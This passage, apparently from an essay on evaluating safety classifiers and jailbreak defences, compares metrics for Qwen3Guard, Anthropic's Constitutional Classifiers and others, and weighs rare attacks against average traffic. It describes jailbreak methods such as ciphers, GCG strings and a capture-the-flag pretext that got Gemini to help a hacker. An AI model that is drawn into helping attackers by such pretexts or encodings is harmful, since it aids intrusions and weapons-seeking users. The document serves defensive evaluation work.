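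The Qwen Team's own classifier, Qwen3Guard, shows how much the ranking can depend on what a developer counts as unsafe. It labels each prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. For the 8B version, loose mode scores higher on ToxicChat (82.8% to 68.9%), while strict mode scores higher on WildGuardTest (88.9% to 85.6%). The two smaller versions show the same reversal. Since both modes use the same model, the reversal must come from the treatment of controversial prompts.

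The Qwen Team calculates Qwen3Guard's average using whichever mode scored better on each of seven test sets. The 8B version averages 90.0% this way, ahead of PolyGuard's 87.0%. But an operator has to pick one mode, and with either mode alone the 8B version averages about 86%, slightly behind PolyGuard.

*RealGuard* (2026) retested how well Qwen3Guard judges chatbot replies, using five test sets, none of which was sampled from real traffic. Strict mode scored higher overall than loose mode at all three model sizes (81.3% against 79.1% for the 8B version). A developer who saw only these results would choose strict mode, but it might then flag far too many prompts from real users.

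Reversals can also occur when the share of harmful prompts has no effect on the score. *HoloAegis* (2026) compares a new, very small classifier of that name with two others by AUC, the chance that a harmful prompt outscores a harmless one:

| Classifier | ToxicChat | XSTest | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoloAegis | 0.962 | 0.625 | 0.987 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.862 | 0.798 | 0.340 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.963 | 0.982 | 0.789 |

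HoloAegis and WildGuard perform about equally well on ToxicChat. WildGuard is far better on XSTest and HoloAegis is far better on HarmBench, so either could look like the clear winner depending on which constructed set is used. The HarmBench sample must include some harmless prompts, because calculating AUC requires both harmful and harmless examples. With those prompts included, WildGuard looks much weaker than its F1 of 98.9% suggests.

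*HoloAegis* points out that the harm categories Google built ShieldGemma to detect do not cover the copyright, phishing and manipulation requests in HarmBench. This may partly explain ShieldGemma's low AUC of 0.340 on HarmBench, but ignoring those requests should push the AUC towards 0.5. An AUC of 0.340 means that ShieldGemma usually rated a harmless prompt as more dangerous than a harmful one, which missing categories alone don't explain.

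### Anthropic's classifiers

When Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers, the safeguards in its public challenge, it measured both how well they resisted attacks and how often they refused real traffic. The classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic first offered rewards to people who could get past a prototype and obtain answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody found a jailbreak that drew reasonably detailed answers to all ten. But the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service.

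Anthropic then improved its method and tested a new version on a sample of the attack prompts from that programme. The model without classifiers gave harmful answers to about 14% of these prompts, the prototype to 0.5%, and the new version to even fewer. The new version also refused only about 1.74% of traffic. The attack results alone would have shown a small improvement over an already strong prototype. Even that improvement is uncertain, because people had written the prompts to beat the prototype, which made them unusually hard for it, and nobody had yet attacked the new version directly.

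For its main automated test, Anthropic trained classifiers to block information about chemical weapons and composed new jailbreaks from known techniques. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attacks from 86% to less than 5%. The initial rate was high partly because Anthropic had removed any attack that failed on a model without safety training. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

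In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic compares four later systems. The *exchange classifier* judges each reply together with the prompt that led to it, and the *two-stage* system sends only suspicious exchanges to its more expensive classifier. The *production-grade* system replaces the first stage with a probe of the chatbot's internal activity. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it draws answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives:

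| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production-grade | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production-grade system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, while the two-stage system refuses the least traffic. Their refusal rates differ by 14 conversations in every 100,000. The difference in vulnerabilities is less certain, because testers found one in the production-grade system and five in the two-stage system. If the production-grade system were as vulnerable as the two-stage system, testers making 198,000 queries would still find at most one vulnerability nearly half the time. The production-grade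 system also needs about an eighth as much compute, which is a much clearer reason to prefer it.

Neither measure is enough by itself because a developer can perfect either one at the expense of the other. A refusal rate is also not quite a false positive rate, because it includes correct refusals. The production-grade system refuses 50 of every 100,000 conversations. If 1 conversation in 100,000 were a real request for help with a weapon and the system caught every one, 49 of every 50 refusals would be mistakes, a precision of 2%. The system would still wrongly refuse only about 1 conversation in 2,000, which a developer might well accept to block such requests.

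Anthropic's headline comparison, a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, exaggerates the progress shown in its own table. The 0.38% figure comes from the earlier chemical-weapons classifiers, but Anthropic's later version of the last-generation design refused 0.073% of traffic.

Public logs were only a rough substitute for production traffic. Anthropic set both the last-generation system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but in production the last-generation system refused nearly twice as much as the exchange classifier. Differences in users or their requests may account for some of the gap, because the two systems protected different Claude models and Anthropic took the figures from the first week after each deployment.

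The refusal rate on production traffic averages over very different users. The chemical-weapons classifiers raised refusals more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. In the later work, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, even though Anthropic had set them all to refuse the same share of WildChat. A company that serves chemists would need to measure refusals on its own customers' questions before choosing a version.

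## How much an attack should count when few users attempt it

Ciphers and optimised strings feature heavily in jailbreak research but seem to be rare among ordinary users. A developer might argue that, because the harm an attack causes depends on how often people use it, evaluators should spend most of their limited time and money testing what people actually send. On this view, failures on rare attacks should hardly affect the choice between two models.

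Piet and colleagues reason similarly when deciding which jailbreaks their detector should catch. They leave out optimised strings, such as those from GCG, because these are less common, costly to produce and hard to make without expertise. They also assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. The argument for discounting rare attacks needs a similar assumption, which is the easiest part of the argument to dispute.

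Reports on serious attackers give some support to the claim that exotic attacks are rare. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes state-linked hackers who told Gemini, Google's chatbot, that it was a security expert, which the group calls a simple form of attack. It adds that malicious users, like everyone else, mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* covers an earlier Google study of hacking groups from more than 20 countries. None of these groups had found a new technique, though Google could describe only the attackers it had noticed.

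Limited testing effort is a much stronger reason to skip some rare attacks than others. A short program can encode a whole set of harmful requests, and Zhu and colleagues applied all 28 of their jailbreaks without a language model, using templates and, for the ciphers, an encoding step. Skipping attacks like these saves very little effort. Expert red-teamers' time is scarcer, so how rare an attack is matters more when deciding what they should look for. Even then, evaluators can test a rare attack, report the result separately and give it little weight in an average.

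### Attackers choose what works

In the invented example, Method A is safer than Method B until encoded requests rise from 1% to about 7.5% of harmful requests. But under Method A, encoding a request raises the chance of a harmful answer from about 2% to 40%, making it about 21 times as likely. Under Method B, the chance is about 5% either way. If attackers learn this, they have a strong reason to encode their requests under Method A and hardly any under Method B. Method A would become the worse choice if attackers encoded only about 1 in 15 of the harmful requests they now send unencoded.

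The share of encoded requests in a log depends on the defence that was running when people wrote them. An operator who measures a share of 1% under Method B can't assume it would stay at 1% under Method A.

In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied how readily people switch to a successful attack in Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player writes instructions for a language model that guards a virtual bank account. Players attack one another's accounts by sending text meant to make the model reply "access granted", and they can read every attack on their own account. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them.

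Some failed attacks produced a reply that began with "access granted" and then continued, which the game did not count as a success. Players reused these about as rarely as other failed attacks, so they seem to have copied successful attacks and ignored ones that only looked promising. But the game rewarded attacking and probably attracted people who enjoyed it, so a chatbot's users may switch to successful attacks much more slowly.

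Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a real attacker who made a similar switch. Gemini refused to help a hacker with links to China find weaknesses in a compromised system. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal competition in which people practise breaking into computers, and Gemini helped. After this worked, the hacker used the same excuse for phishing and other tasks. The excuse took only a sentence of ordinary English, and exotic attacks may become common only when such simple excuses stop working.

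An attack's success rate does not fully explain how often people choose it, though. In the red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* analyses, about half the dialogues used impersonation or fiction, but a different family of attacks had the highest success rate, at 17.2%. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest, at 9.4%. Participants may have chosen attacks that were familiar or easy to write, and few could have known the success rates in advance.

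WildChat messages stayed about as complex after the models' June 2023 update, which is the main evidence that ordinary users don't adapt much. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level and that talk of an escalating arms race is misplaced. But their measures could easily miss the change that matters for Method A. Even if they had identified every encoded request, a rise in such requests from 1% to 7.5% of a group could shift Cliff's delta by at most 0.13, which they would classify as negligible.

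A developer who can respond quickly has more reason to discount rare attacks. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels, the share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. In Tensor Trust, when players changed their defences after a successful attack, the success rate of the same kind of attack against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. The operator of Method A could monitor the share of encoded requests and switch methods if it rose. But this requires a tool that recognises encoded requests, and Piet and colleagues say that retraining a detector on its own labels fails when an attack is completely new.

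Attackers who adapt to a defence have broken defences that stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), about one adaptive attempt in three succeeded against such defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises evaluations that rely on fixed sets.

### When one success is enough

How often a model fails is a good guide to harm when the failures are similarly severe and their effects add up. A thousand insults, for example, are roughly a thousand times as bad as one. But when a model gives instructions for a weapon, the first complete answer may cause most of the harm, because the user can save it and pass it on.

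Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of producing even one such failure, and evaluators would need to simulate about 30 million to raise that chance to 95%. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily.

The average failure rate also doesn't show whether an attacker can cause the failure on purpose. Suppose one conversation in 10 million contains a harmful request written in a particular cipher, and the model always answers it. Anyone who knows the cipher can then get a harmful answer every time. If the model instead failed at random in one conversation in 10 million, the average would be the same, but nobody could exploit the failure reliably. A small constructed test of the cipher would distinguish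 the two cases.

An attacker with a working method can also use it many times. Google Threat Intelligence Group's 2026 report describes a state-linked group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software vulnerabilities, and other attackers who registered accounts automatically to get around usage limits. A single group could make a rare kind of prompt much more common within days.

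The reply to this objection is that severity can justify testing almost anything. If a disaster is bad enough, its expected harm is large even when its probability is tiny, so evaluators could spend their whole budget on attacks that nobody will ever use. To limit this, they can require a plausible route to the harm. Someone must want the answer, be able to find or make the attack, and gain something from the model that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. A cipher that draws out detailed weapons instructions might meet these conditions, but an optimised string that makes a model swear probably doesn't, even if it works reliably.

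### Whether published attacks reach users

If attacks spread from research papers to ordinary users, they could become much more common than they are in today's logs. Creo and colleagues suggest that academic research may be the only source of truly novel and complex jailbreaks. They call publication an *information hazard* (a risk of harm from spreading true information) because laypeople could copy an advanced attack before developers respond. Their data can't test this because the conversations don't show what users had read.

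There is some evidence that attackers copy public prompts. According to Computer Weekly, Google found a "handful" of cases in which hackers tried publicly known jailbreaks on Gemini. One group pasted public prompts and added basic instructions for encoding text from a file. Gemini supplied some conversion code but refused a follow-up request for the same code in another programming language. These prompts may have come from forums, so the cases are only weak evidence that attackers take prompts from research papers.

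*JailbreakHunter* (2024) presents a tool for finding jailbreaks in chat logs. An expert trying out the tool found a jailbreak that a research paper had already described. The user may have copied it from the paper, but researchers also collect jailbreaks from users, so it is unclear from this example whether the jailbreak appeared first in the paper or among users.

An attack that spreads may still not work. *PrompTrend* (2025) traced jailbreaks across online communities and found that 42.9% first appeared on Discord. Attacks from Discord succeeded against commercial models 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub, a site for sharing code. But people can adapt an attack after a developer blocks it. Shen and colleagues found that paraphrasing jailbreaks could defeat a safeguard OpenAI had introduced against them. A search for a published attack's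 exact wording would miss such variants.

Tensor Trust shows copying most clearly because the game recorded who had received each text and when. Of the successful attacks that made a model grant access directly, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had received from someone else before first using it. Players who were already attacking others did most of the copying, and few newcomers took it up. If the same is true outside the game, publishing an attack mainly helps existing attackers. Chen and colleagues propose testing whether reports could describe a technique without printing the full text. Such reports might help defenders while making copying harder.

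No study seems to have tracked how often a particular research attack appears in ordinary chat logs. Researchers could do this roughly by counting GCG-like strings in WildChat before and after July 2023, when Zou and colleagues published GCG.

### The cost in false refusals

Defending against rare attacks can make a model worse for people who never attempt one. Suppose that 1 request in 100 is harmful and 1% of the harmful requests are encoded. Out of 100,000 requests, 10 are harmful and encoded, and Method A answers four of them. Blocking encoded text would prevent all four answers. But if 1 in 1,000 harmless requests also contains encoded text, such as a file a programmer is trying to fix, the block would stop 99 harmless requests, or about 25 for every harmful answer prevented. That may be justified if the four answers concern nerve agents but not if they are insults.

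The hacker's capture-the-flag excuse poses the same problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the prompts would have been harmless from a real contestant. Refusing everyone who mentions such a contest would defeat this excuse, but it would also turn away students learning to secure computers.

A developer can act against rare attackers without refusing every prompt that resembles theirs. Piet and colleagues built a second detector for unfamiliar jailbreaks, which extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt and tries it with other harmful questions. It wrongly flags about 1% of harmless prompts, and they suggest using it to alert human analysts to possible new threats. Google closes the accounts of attackers it identifies. These measures may come too late if one answer is enough to cause serious harm.

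### Choosing between an average and a worst case

An average over traffic suits decisions about common failures that do limited harm and that the developer can correct, because such failures should count for more when they affect more people. Examples include choosing the chatbot version that insults users least often, checking whether an update has increased false refusals, and estimating how many flagged conversations moderators will have to review.

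A worst-case test suits decisions where one successful attack could cause severe or irreversible harm and attackers are likely to keep trying. It is the right basis for deciding whether a model that could help someone make a weapon has strong enough safeguards to be released. It also matters more when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't recall copies after discovering a new attack.

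The worst result in a test is only the worst that the evaluators found, and a better attacker might do more damage. Evaluators therefore need to state the skill, time and number of attempts they allowed. A requirement that no attacker could ever succeed would be impossible to verify.

Developers can combine the two approaches by setting a maximum failure rate for attacks on the most dangerous topics, then choosing the method with the lowest average failure rate among those that stay within the limit. With a limit of 10%, Method A's 40% failure rate on encoded requests would rule it out for those topics. Method B would pass, although its average failure rate in current traffic is about twice as high. For less dangerous topics, developers might set no limit and prefer Method A.

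That preference still depends on how likely attackers are to adapt. If encoded requests stay at 1% of harmful requests, Method A gives 2.4 fewer harmful answers per 100 harmful requests than Method B. If they rise to 20%, Method A gives 4.7 more. If those are the only two possibilities and every harmful answer counts equally, Method A is better only when the chance of the rise is below about one in three.
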